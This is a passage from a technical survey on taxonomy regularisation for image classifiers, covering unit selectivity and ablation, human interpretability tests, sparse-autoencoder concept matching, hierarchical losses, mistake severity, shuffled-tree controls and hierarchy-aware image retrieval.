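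The rotation experiment from the first section used this count, which fell by 80% when the layer was rotated. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer in small steps, and the count fell as the rotation grew. A randomly rotated copy of the layer is therefore a useful baseline for any test of single units, because it shows how many "detectors" the test finds when the units have no special status.

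### Removing the unit

A unit can match a category perfectly but have no effect on the rest of the network. Setting the unit's output to zero shows whether it has an effect. Morcos and colleagues did this for units in several networks and compared the resulting damage with the selectivity index. The rank correlation was 0.095 for a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so the more selective units in the second network were, if anything, less important.

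They measured damage by the loss over all classes, which can hide a large effect on a few. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on cheetahs from 80% to 40% in a network with 100 classes, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but found that it severely reduces accuracy on some classes. According to Leavitt and Morcos, those were not always the classes for which the unit was selective, and gains on other classes often offset the damage.

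Even accuracy per class can miss the effect of removing a superclass unit, so a better measure is the change in the category's total probability, both for pictures of its members and for other pictures. Suppose the scores for a cheetah picture are 5 for cheetah, 3 each for jaguar, leopard and bus, and 2 for train, and that a felid unit contributes 1.5 to each cat's score. Removing the unit lowers the cats' scores to 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The network still predicts "cheetah", so accuracy does not change, and the odds between the cats stay the same. But the total probability of felid falls from 0.87 to 0.60.

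A small effect can also be misleading. If two units both detect felids, removing either may change little because the other remains, so it helps to remove units in groups. A large effect shows only that the network depends on the unit, as in the removal test on gated filters. The same test works on the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes suppressing a feature, for example one for blue plumage, and checking whether the model's predictions about birds change as expected.

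Removing units can't show whether a network had to learn selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding the selectivity index to the loss, so that training either rewarded or penalised it. Penalising it in ResNet-18 lowered the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 51.57% to 53.60%. Rewarding it reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. To check whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units into mixtures of them, they searched for the mixtures with the highest possible index and found that this maximum had fallen too.

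This suggests that making units nameable may involve a trade-off, but the evidence covers only leaf classes. A perfect felid unit, which responds equally to all three cat classes and to no vehicle, has a leaf index of 0.33. A regulariser that rewards the leaf index would push it towards responding to a single cat class. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with the index computed over superclasses. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units are important for learning in the first few passes over the data.

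### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Nameable units are meant to help people, and only a test with people can show whether they do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest such test at the time. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

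The study covered 767 units from nine models, with about 30 participants per unit. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved accuracy, and GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study, did at least as well as the newest ones. Synthetic images designed to excite the unit helped people less than photographs did.

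The 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme images for two models. Scores fell sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. People who have seen only a unit's most activating images evidently know little about how it responds to ordinary ones. Network Dissection has the same weakness, because it uses only the strongest 0.5% of activations.

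Thirty answers per unit are enough to compare models but not individual units. If a unit's true score is 80%, chance can shift its measured score by up to about 14 points either way. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. They looked for a cheaper substitute, but neither how compact a unit's activation is nor how rarely the unit fires predicts how well people understand it. This casts doubt on the part-template method, which trains filters to fire in one compact spot on the assumption that this makes them easier to interpret.

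Later work has improved the controls. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version with 174 participants, some of whom saw no examples at all. People may guess well without examples, for instance because one of the two images is more striking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, builds this comparison into its measure:

utility = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

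If people are right 80% of the time with examples and 55% without, the utility is 0.25. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes another useful control, in which participants also judge the channels of an untrained network with the same design. The participants match groups of 24 images instead of single images, so one odd image matters less. Dreyer and colleagues proposed automatic scores for how clear a unit's theme is and how many themes it has, and checked them against people's judgements.

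None of these tests measures whether the unit matches a category. People could predict the responses of a unit for red things almost perfectly, even though no animal taxonomy has a category for red things. The pairs used to test a supposed felid unit should separate felids from whatever else might explain the images that activate it most, for example by setting a plain brown lion against a leopard-print cushion.

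### Sparse autoencoders and human concepts

Sparse autoencoders are now the usual way to look for nameable features in newer vision models. Two papers from 2026 tested how well those features match human concepts and whether they form sensible hierarchies.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with human labels for the same images. The labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as belly colour, and 80 kinds of everyday object. For each label, they computed the F1 score of the best single feature and of the best combination of up to three features, counting a combination as firing if any of its features fired.

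Suppose a collection has ten pictures of each class in the toy tree. Feature A fires on every cheetah and jaguar, and feature B fires on every leopard and on two buses. For "felid", A alone has 20 correct responses and 10 misses, so its F1 is 40/50 = 0.80. Together, A and B have 30 correct responses and two false alarms, for an F1 of 60/62 = 0.97. Combinations consistently scored higher than single features in the experiments, so the autoencoders had often split one human concept among several features. The combined score fairly measures what the features contain, but only the single-feature score bears on unit alignment.

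A feature can match a category because of context. One feature matched to "sports ball", for example, responded most strongly to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore also tested features on edited images. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid belly to a striped one, or to erase one object from a scene. The score is the change in how often the features for the added attribute fire, minus the change for the removed one. If the firing rate rises by 55 percentage points for the "striped" features and falls by 40 points for the "solid" features, the score is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. This test could catch an error like the rail detector's.

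The two kinds of score sometimes conflicted. For one common type of autoencoder trained on birds, adding more features improved the match with the labels but made the response to edits much worse. More features make chance matches more likely, even with random weights, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder. Edits also changed the features for unedited attributes in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes, rates the researchers consider low.

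A simple linear classifier, trained on the labels and given the same image vectors, matched the concepts far better than any autoencoder's features did. The vectors therefore contained the information, but the autoencoders had not isolated it. As a basic check, the researchers also tested whether several older interpretability scores could distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature, hardly differed between the two. Another score was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

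In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) treated one feature as the parent of another if it was active in at least about 90% of the cases where the other was. For example, a felid feature would be the parent of a cheetah feature if nearly every picture that activated "cheetah" also activated "felid". They then checked whether parents were more general than their children, whether siblings were alike, and whether the activation strengths of parent and child rose together.

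Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. In a standard autoencoder trained on vectors from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, about a third of the 6,144 features had a place in the hierarchy. A variant that learns to rebuild its input at several levels of sparsity did better, with over 1,100 features at the third level or below. Some of its groups were sensible, such as one that went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. Others were less sensible. Angels appeared among the birds, probably because of their wings, and a "pool" feature covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, because CLIP had learned from captions.

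The main obstacle was absorption, in which a general feature can stop firing when a more specific one fires, because the autoencoder needs less activity to use one feature than two. If a cheetah feature replaced a felid feature in this way, the felid feature would respond to jaguars and leopards but not to cheetahs, and its coverage would drop to 2/3. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. It affected all the types of autoencoder they could assess.

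One type had a hierarchy fixed in advance, with 361 parent features, each with 16 children. Parents and children fired together as intended, but the children rarely had a coherent theme, and most were less specific than their parents.

That conclusion is less certain because Grandien and colleagues used the monosemanticity score to decide which features were more general, and Klotz and colleagues found that the score barely distinguishes trained features from untrained ones. But when Grandien and colleagues applied the score to ImageNet's own tree, it ranked the child category as more specific than the parent in 94% of cases. They also give examples in which the pictures that most strongly activate the child features have nothing obvious in common, so the failure of the built-in hierarchy is probably real.

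### Extracting category features or training for them

A sparse autoencoder can be applied to an existing model without changing its accuracy, which is a big advantage for large models that few people can afford to retrain. It can also find categories that nobody specified, such as the features for whole superclasses in DINOv2. However, practitioners can't choose which features it learns. Someone who needs a felid feature may get one that doesn't respond to cheetahs, or three features that split felids between them.

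If the categories are known in advance, a linear classifier trained on the network's activations is the stronger competitor to taxonomy regularisation. Both need labels, and the classifier takes little compute to train. However, it shows only that the activations contain information about the categories, which the network may not use to reach its answer.

The best argument for training with a taxonomy is that it could give the network a felid unit that its answer depends on. The methods that come closest assign axes or prototypes to superclasses, but their published results don't include the measurements described here. The autoencoder with the built-in hierarchy is a reason for doubt, although it had a harder task because it learned without category labels. For now, extraction is the sensible choice for a large existing model. Training for units may be worthwhile for a specialised classifier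 with a trusted taxonomy, such as one for bird species, if it beats a linear classifier on an ordinary network in a removal test. Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the upper levels of the hierarchy and letting training discover the rest, a compromise that fits the earlier advice on choosing a tree.

### A minimum set of measurements

A paper that claims to have produced category units should report at least the following, for all the units in a layer and not just the best ones:

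1. **Fit to the tree.** Give each unit's best category, its level, and the F1 score for individual pictures. Choose the category on one half of the held-out images and compute the score on the other half, since the best of a hundred categories will look good by luck.
2. **Hits and false alarms.** Give the hit rate for every leaf class in the category and the highest false-alarm rate for any class outside it. These expose a felid unit that ignores leopards or responds to buses.
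3. **Location.** Report the overlap with outlined objects. If there are no outlines, use pictures that show the usual context without the object, such as an empty railway track.
4. **Use.** Report how much the category's total probability changes when the unit is removed, separately for members and non-members, and repeat the test with groups of similar units.
5. **Prediction by people.** Test a random sample of units with moderately activating images, and include participants who see no examples.

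The first three measurements should also cover an ordinary network of the same design and a randomly rotated copy of the regularised layer. Hierarchical precision and mistake severity belong in a separate table, because they describe the network's predictions.

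## What taxonomy regularisation does to accuracy

Published methods have both raised and lowered accuracy. Goo and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.70 points with min-pooling and difference-pooling, and Chan and colleagues report that HACE improved the recognition of aircraft families by 7.21% on average. Liang and colleagues' class-specific gates lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.92 points. The effect seems to depend on what each method constrains and how strongly. A mild preference for the tree in the output loss lowers accuracy little or not at all, while a strong one weakens training on the leaf classes. In the most direct experiment so far, rewarding single units for responding to one leaf class lowered accuracy at every strength tested.

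### Milder mistakes, but more of them

Bertinetto and colleagues tested HXE and soft labels at many strengths on tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, with one loss or the other, then chose a mild and a strong setting of each for the final test. A larger α makes HXE stronger, and a smaller β makes soft labels stronger.

In the table, mistake severity is the average LCA height over the wrong predictions only. The next column is the average over all images, with a correct answer counted as 0. The last column is the average over the network's 20 best guesses.

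| Dataset | Loss | Error (%) | Mistake severity | Average distance, all images | Average distance, 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H | cross-entropy | 31.58 | 6.97 | 2.20 | 7.05 |
| | HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31 | 6.87 | 2.22 | 6.89 |
| | HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24 | 6.58 | 2.45 | 6.14 |
| | soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72 | 6.98 | 2.21 | 7.04 |
| | soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29 | 6.62 | 2.47 | 6.26 |
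| iNaturalist | cross-entropy | 44.04 | 2.43 | 1.07 | 2.87 |
| | HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01 | 2.33 | 1.03 | 2.70 |
| | HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06 | 2.16 | 1.13 | 2.30 |
| | soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| | soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54 | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.99 |

On tieredImageNet-H, strong HXE lowered mistake severity from 6.97 to 6.58, which looks like an improvement until we count the mistakes. The average distance over all images is the error rate times the severity:

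cross-entropy: 0.3158 × 6.97 = 2.20

HXE, α = 0.5: 0.3724 × 6.58 = 2.45

On average, the regularised network's answers therefore ended up further from the truth. It gets 566 more images wrong out of 10,000. If the original mistakes had stayed as they were, the additional ones would have an average severity of about 4.4, mild enough to lower the average severity of all mistakes even though the network got worse. That overall average would have had to fall to 5.9 to offset the additional mistakes.

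The mild settings did better on iNaturalist. Both left the error rate unchanged and lowered the average distance from 1.07 to 1.03. The gain is small and its reliability uncertain, because Bertinetto and colleagues averaged five epochs (passes over the training images) from one training run instead of repeating the training.

The lower-ranked guesses changed much more. With β = 30 on iNaturalist, the average distance of the 20 best guesses fell from 2.87 to 2.29 without increasing errors. This would help a naturalist who picks a species from a list of suggestions, but not someone who sees only the first answer.

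The average distance in the hierarchy between a network's first answer and the correct one usually favours the same networks as error rate. The ImageNet organisers stopped using a hierarchical score because it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary error. The two measures can disagree. *InformedXRD* (2026), a benchmark for identifying crystal symmetry from X-ray diffraction, compared five models on 325 examples. The most accurate model was not the one whose mistakes were closest to the correct answers in the hierarchy. But a paired test found no significant difference in severity between those two models (p = 0.58), so the evidence for a real difference is weak.

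### Re-ranking predictions at test time

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) counted the mistakes at each height of the tree in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. They found that as they strengthened HXE or soft labels, the number of severe mistakes stayed about the same and the number of mild ones grew. This supports the explanation that the lower average severity came largely from new, mild mistakes.

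They recommend conditional risk minimisation, the rule that Garg and colleagues later tested on CIFAR-100. It leaves the network alone and picks the class with the lowest expected distance from the truth:

risk of answering *k* = Σ (LCA height of *k* and *j*) × P(*j*)

The sum runs over all classes *j*. Suppose an ordinary network gives a blurry picture probabilities of 0.40 for bus, 0.35 for cheetah and 0.25 for jaguar. Answering "bus" has a risk of 2 × 0.60 = 1.20. Answering "cheetah" has a risk of 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.05, so the rule selects "cheetah" although a bus is more likely. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule gives a lower average distance.

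Karthik and colleagues prove that the rule never changes an answer whose probability is above 0.5. Suppose the network's top answer is cheetah, with probability *p*, and the LCA of cheetah and another class has height *h*. Switching to that class adds *h* to the distance if the picture shows a cheetah and reduces it by at most *h* otherwise. The switch therefore raises the risk by at least *h*(2*p* − 1), which is positive if *p* exceeds 0.5.

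Deep networks are usually confident, so the rule changes few first answers. In the experiments it barely lowered accuracy and reduced the average distance of first answers only slightly. It mainly improved the order of the remaining guesses, where it beat every network trained with the tree. None of those networks clearly beat ordinary cross-entropy on the distance of the first answer either, so anyone who wants only a better list of guesses has little reason to retrain.

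The same experiments cast some doubt on whether soft labels bring a gain on iNaturalist without a trade-off. Karthik and colleagues cropped the images differently, which lowered the error of the cross-entropy baseline to 40.4%. With the same cropping, soft labels with β = 30 had a higher error of 41.8% and a slightly larger average distance (0.976 against 0.960).

However, training with β = 200 still gave an error of 41.2% and an average distance of 0.999. At that setting each sibling's target is less than a billionth of the true class's, so the loss is practically ordinary cross-entropy. More than half of the apparent increase in error at β = 30 therefore also occurred in a run where the tree had no effective influence. Compared with that run, β = 30 reduced the average distance but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. The effects of mild regularisation are evidently no larger than the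 differences between training runs that should have been equivalent.

Re-ranking also needs reliable probabilities. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a network that is 90% confident but right 80% of the time has a gap of 10 points. On tieredImageNet-H, this error was 1.6% for cross-entropy, 6.3% for HXE with α = 0.6, and 59.0% for soft labels with β = 5. Rescaling the scores with a constant fitted on validation images reduced the soft-label error to 10.9%.

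Soft labels predictably cause poor calibration because they change the ideal probabilities. HXE leaves these probabilities unchanged, and on iNaturalist a model trained with a moderate HXE setting was at least as well calibrated as one trained with cross-entropy.

*To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) later extended the test-time approach by deriving decision rules suited to different hierarchical measures. It reports improvements over simpler rules in some settings. It does not address how to obtain accurate probabilities, but suggests hierarchical training or recalibration as possible next steps.

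### Closer mistakes at the same accuracy

If two networks make the same number of mistakes, a lower average severity cannot come from extra mild mistakes. Two recent studies compare networks that make nearly the same number.

Ke (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification*, trained hierarchical and flat networks to identify 82 species of diatoms, which are microscopic algae with glassy shells. The hierarchical network has separate heads for class, order, family, genus and species. Each head receives the image features and the probabilities from all the heads above it. A mask then rules out every category outside the parent already chosen. The flat network predicts only the species, and the higher ranks are looked up in the taxonomic tree.

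Both networks misidentified 67 of the 219 test images:

| Closest shared category of the true and predicted species | Hierarchical network | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| genus | 62 | 45 |
| family | 0 | 1 |
| order | 2 | 3 |
| class | 2 | 15 |
| none | 1 | 3 |

The hierarchical network stayed in the right genus in 92.5% of its mistakes, compared with 67.2% for the flat one. The average number of levels between the predicted and true species, over all images, fell from 0.598 to 0.370. The mask explains this large difference, because once the network has chosen the right genus, it cannot name a species from any other. Without the mask, the species head was right only 42.0% of the time, because training had always given it the correct genus and it had never had to reject species from other genera.

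The two networks were trained differently. Ke trained the hierarchical network in stages, starting with the class labels of up to 3,522 images and adding one level at a time, but describes no such stages for the flat network. Each stage also had its own random split into training and test images. If those splits were independent, about 70% of the final test images would have been in the training set of any given earlier stage. The hierarchical network would then have seen many of them with their correct genus, family, order or class, the levels where it did better.

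The comparison also uses a single training run, and an appendix gives the flat network's accuracy as 67.9% instead of 69.4%. The result is promising, but it needs repeating with the same fixed test set and preliminary training for both networks.

*H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) reports a better controlled comparison, with three training runs per method and a shared training recipe. Its network has a head at every branching point that estimates the evidence for each child category. In the standard version, each child's probability is its evidence plus 1, divided by the sum of these values over all the children. At the root of the toy tree, evidence of 8 for felid and 0 for vehicle gives felid a probability of 9/10, while no evidence for either gives it 1/2. As in several earlier methods, the probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

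On photographs of 100 aircraft variants, the taxonomy-regularised network was 54.9% accurate and an ordinary one 53.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. When the taxonomy-regularised network was wrong, it named a variant from the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary network.

Liu and Zhuang also trained a version with the same tree but ordinary softmax at each branching point. Its accuracy was 54.2% on the aircraft and 32.0% on photographs of skin lesions, against 53.6% and 32.9% for the flat network, so the tree alone brought no clear gain in accuracy. They do not report how severe this version's mistakes were, so it is unclear whether the tree or the evidence-based loss kept mistakes closer to the correct class.

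The ordinary network's probabilities may also contain more information about manufacturers than its top predictions show. When Liu and Zhuang added up the leaf probabilities for each manufacturer and chose the highest total, the two networks were almost level, at 78.0% and 77.1%. A test-time rule might therefore reduce the difference in severity, but they did not include one in the comparison.

On the skin lesions, one four-way decision accounted for 70–74% of all leaf errors. Giving the networks the correct answer to a coarse decision raised leaf accuracy from about 57% to 79%. A regulariser that only helps separate closely related lesions can prevent few of those errors, which may be why so many methods reach similar accuracy.

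The weights on the levels help explain why these two methods kept their accuracy and strong HXE did not. Ke's loss gives the species level a weight of 1.5 and the class level 0.8, and Liu and Zhuang weight every level equally. Both therefore add or preserve training on the leaf classes. Strong HXE nearly removes that training in the deepest parts of tieredImageNet-H, where the last decision has almost no weight in the loss. Accuracy also fell sharply when Sani and Anand shifted their loss towards superclasses.

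### Rewarding and penalising selective units

So far the constraints have applied to predictions. The selectivity experiment by Leavitt and Morcos, introduced in the previous section, applied one to single units. Its loss was:

total loss = cross-entropy − α × (average selectivity index)

Here a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The program averages the index over the units in each convolutional layer, then over the layers, excluding the output layer. The researchers trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting, far more than in most of the studies described here.

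Penalising selectivity improved the accuracy of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The gain peaked at α = −1, with the two points reported earlier, and had disappeared at α = −3, where the units were only about a third as selective as in the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 gained nothing from the penalty but could lose 60% of its selectivity without becoming less accurate.

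Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy from the weakest setting (α = 0.1) upwards, and by α = 5 ResNet-18's accuracy had fallen to about 25%. In ResNet-20 the reward also left many units permanently inactive, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents this, but accuracy still collapsed.

Besides searching for selective mixtures of units, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis to check whether the penalty had merely rotated the selectivity out of individual units and into mixtures of them. This method finds the mixtures of units in two layers that correlate most strongly, and its result doesn't change if either layer is rotated. If the penalty had only rotated the features, a penalised network would be as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. It was less similar to the ordinary network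 at every penalty strength in ResNet-20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet-18.

This shows that the features had changed, but not that they had become less selective. The search for selective mixtures tested whether they had, and the highest index it found hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty may therefore have left selective mixtures in those layers, which are close to where most taxonomy regularisers act.

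The experiment is a serious warning for methods that assign every unit to one leaf class. It applies less directly to taxonomy regularisation in general, because the reward favours units for leaf classes over units for superclasses. The early layers of ResNet-18 also have only 64 filters each, so if every filter responded to one class, at least 136 of the 200 classes would have no filter of their own there. Superclasses are fewer, and a filter for a superclass can serve many leaf classes.

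Accuracy still dropped immediately when Leavitt and Morcos applied the reward to the last three convolutional layers alone. Sparing the early layers, which need to detect edges and textures that many classes share, is therefore not enough to prevent the loss. Rewarding superclass units might do less harm. Sani and Anand's network gives some reason to think so, because it matched ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 with an axis for every category, but those axes belong to an added layer just before the output.

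### Replications and disagreements

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* extended the experiment to ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos both took part, so it is not an independent replication. A mild penalty on selectivity (α = −1) in the early and middle layers made little difference to accuracy, so the gain on Tiny ImageNet did not carry over. Rewarding selectivity still reduced accuracy, although the researchers applied the reward only during the first one to four epochs.

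The penalty's effect on accuracy depended heavily on when it was applied. At α = −20, a penalty kept on from the first epoch caused a lasting drop in accuracy, but one that started an epoch later had almost no effect. Networks penalised for only the first four epochs recovered by epoch 20.

Selectivity also affects accuracy on altered photographs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested the networks on images with added noise, blur and similar faults. Penalising selectivity raised ResNet-18's accuracy on these images from 13.5% to 17%, and results for ResNet-50 were similar. On images deliberately altered to cause misclassification, the penalty lowered accuracy and more selective networks did better. The preferred level of selectivity therefore depends on which kind of alteration is likely when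 the network is used.

Other researchers dispute that interpretable units must reduce performance. Their work usually concerns monosemanticity, meaning that a unit responds to a single feature, which need not be a leaf class. A felid unit could therefore be monosemantic despite its low leaf index.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that small networks could become more monosemantic with no loss of performance when few features were present in each input. Adding units to each layer also helped but required more computation. This suggests that a shortage of units may cause some of the harm to accuracy, though the tasks were artificial and the researchers knew the useful features in advance.

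*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that monosemantic features do better on tests of robustness, including training on few examples. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites recent evidence both for and against encouraging monosemanticity during training, and describes the question as unsettled. None of this work tests networks with a unit for each superclass.

### Setting the strength

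The designer should first decide how much accuracy loss is acceptable for the application, then try several regularisation strengths, including zero, on validation images. Each strength needs several training runs. In the iNaturalist experiments of Karthik and colleagues, two practically identical loss functions gave results 0.85 points apart, so a smaller difference between single runs is weak evidence that one strength is better than another.

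For HXE, a more useful number than α is the weight of the first decision divided by that of the last, since it allows for the height of the tree. In the experiments by Bertinetto and colleagues, a ratio of about 2 cost nothing on iNaturalist. On tieredImageNet-H, a ratio of 11 added 0.7 points to the error and a ratio of 400 added 5.7. A ratio of 2 is therefore a sensible starting point:

α = ln 2 / (number of decisions from root to leaf − 1)

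This rule of thumb gives 0.69 for the toy tree and 0.06 for a tree with 13 decisions. It comes from two datasets, so the designer should still test higher and lower values.

The average distance over all images is better than mistake severity for choosing the settings, but using it assumes that the harm from a mistake is proportional to the mistake's height in the tree. If it isn't, it is better to count the mistakes at each height and weight each count by the actual harm those mistakes cause.

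Suppose an ordinary network makes 60 mistakes within families and 40 across them, while a regularised one makes 90 and 38. If a mistake across families counts ten times as much as one within a family, the weighted totals are 460 and 470, and the ordinary network is better. If it counts twenty times as much, the totals are 860 and 850, and the regularised network is slightly better. The ordinary network with test-time re-ranking belongs in the same comparison, since it needs no retraining.

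A designer who wants nameable units should choose the regularisation strength by measuring how nameable the units are as well as how accurate the network is. The safest design applies the constraint to a late layer with more units than categories, rewards superclass units for responding to all members of their superclass, and keeps the full loss on the leaf classes. Starting the constraint after the first epoch seems prudent because networks are sensitive to interference early in training. But the evidence for a late start comes from experiments that penalised selectivity, and nobody seems to have tested a reward that begins later.

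## Separating the effect of the taxonomy from other effects

Adding a taxonomy loss may soften the targets, add outputs or strengthen the gradients, and researchers often try more settings for the new loss than for the old one. Any of these differences can raise accuracy even if the tree's groupings are meaningless. To credit a gain to the taxonomy, an experimenter has to hold these differences constant and change only which classes the tree groups together.

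### Shuffled trees

The most direct control is a shuffled taxonomy. The experimenter keeps the shape of the tree, assigns the classes to its branches at random, and trains again with the same loss and settings. On the toy tree, one shuffle puts the cheetah, the jaguar and the bus in one family and the leopard and the train in the other. The loss has the same number of terms, but most siblings no longer resemble each other. On CIFAR-100, only about 4% of the sibling pairs in a shuffled tree are siblings in the original.

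Bertinetto and colleagues repeated their HXE and soft-label experiments with randomised trees. Mistake severity and the average distance of the 20 best guesses became much worse on iNaturalist, and the trend was similar on tieredImageNet-H. They conclude that the relationships in the tree must be real for a network to make better mistakes.

However, they measured those distances on the randomised tree, which makes the scores worse even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose a network makes ten errors on the toy tree, three between each pair of cats and one between cheetah and bus. Its mistake severity is 1.1 on the true tree and 1.6 on the shuffled tree above. A fairer test would score an ordinary network on the same random tree and check whether training on that tree improved the score.

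Top-1 error is easier to interpret because it is computed without a tree. It was lower with the random tree than with the real one for several values of α and β. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a visually meaningful tree keeps the network from exploiting brittle correlations.

The weights in the loss suggest a simpler explanation. HXE gives the least weight to choices between siblings, which in a real tree include the hardest choices, such as cheetah against jaguar. A random tree usually puts those two classes in different branches, where the choice between them gets more weight (0.607 instead of 0.368 on the toy tree with α = 0.5), and gives the low weight to easy pairs such as cheetah and bus. Soft labels have a similar effect. A real tree gives jaguar part of the target for a cheetah image, and a random tree moves that part to classes that look nothing like a cheetah. If this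 explanation is right, strong taxonomy losses reduce accuracy partly because a correct tree groups classes that are hard to tell apart.

Lucena (2022), in *Loss Functions for Classification using Structured Entropy*, ran a shuffled control with repeated trials. The paper's loss averages the cross-entropies at four levels of a CIFAR-100 tree. With 5,000 training images and ten trials, it raised accuracy from 29.93% to 30.77% on the leaf classes and from 43.35% to 45.78% on the 20 superclasses. The same loss did worse with randomly permuted classes, so the gain depended on which classes the tree grouped together. However, the control used a single permutation, and the figures come from the best epoch on the test set. With all 50,000 training images, the gain on the leaf classes shrank to four more correct answers out of 10,000.

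A shuffled tree can itself lower accuracy, so the comparison also needs a network trained without a tree. *SEAL* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) sorts unlabelled photographs into classes, some of which have no labelled examples. On 200 bird species, its accuracy was 66.2% with the true orders and families, 60.3% with species labels only, and 30.3% with random groups. The paper takes the drop with random groups as evidence that its gains come from the meaning of the hierarchy. But of the 35.9 points between the true and random groups, only 5.9 are an improvement over using no groups, and the other 30 are damage from the random groups.

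Wang and Paschke (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in *Concept Flow Models*. Their model classifies an image through a series of decisions, each based on how well the image matches verbal concepts such as "whisker pads". A random tree gave the lowest accuracy on all five datasets. On the bird species, it reached 60.44%, compared with 65.79% for a tree built by clustering image features and 65.13% for a model that used the same pool of concepts without a tree. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the random tree was 0.18 percentage points behind one of the two trees built from data.

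### Objective, geometry and tree in image search

*What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (Shi, 2026) separates the effects of the tree, the training objective and hyperbolic geometry on image search. The experiments use frozen DINOv2 features and train only a small projector that reduces each image's 768 features to 32.

A search ranks the photographs in a gallery by their distance from a query. For each matching photograph, precision is the share of matches among the results down to and including its rank. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the matches are at ranks 1 and 4, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all queries.

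Two photographs of one species always share a genus, so a system that recognises species would score well at the genus level without placing related species together. Shi therefore counts a genus match only when the two photographs show different species, and a family match only when they show different genera.

Under these criteria, Shi's formulas no longer count same-species photographs as genus matches but leave them in the ranking, so they count as misses at that level. Suppose a gallery holds two cheetahs, two jaguars and two buses. For a cheetah query, the ideal order is cheetahs, jaguars, buses, which has a class-level precision of 1 but a strict felid-level precision of only (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42. Moving the jaguars to the front would swap the two scores. The measure therefore creates some of the trade-off between levels, and removing the same-species photographs before scoring would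 avoid this.

The main experiment compares two objectives in two geometries. Distance regression trains the distance between two photographs towards 0.2 if they show the same species, 0.5 for the same genus, 0.8 for the same family and 1 otherwise. The contrastive objective draws members of a group together relative to all other photographs in the batch, and weights each level equally. Shi trained every combination for 100 epochs with the same number of parameters, and repeated the experiment from three random starting points. The datasets were CUB, with 200 bird species, and NABirds, where the test classes and their parent groups were absent from training. The middle and high levels are genus and family in CUB, and parent group and "supergroup" in NABirds.

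| Dataset | Objective | Geometry | Class mAP | Middle mAP | High mAP | Mean of middle and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | regression | Euclidean | 0.617 | 0.499 | 0.564 | 0.531 |
| | regression | hyperbolic | 0.635 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| | contrastive | Euclidean | 0.514 | 0.548 | 0.612 | 0.580 |
| | contrastive | hyperbolic | 0.455 | 0.541 | 0.626 | 0.583 |
| NABirds | regression | Euclidean | 0.683 | 0.199 | 0.483 | 0.341 |
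| | regression | hyperbolic | 0.684 | 0.197 | 0.489 | 0.343 |
| | contrastive | Euclidean | 0.466 | 0.230 | 0.546 | 0.388 |
| | contrastive | hyperbolic | 0.439 | 0.225 | 0.549 | 0.387 |

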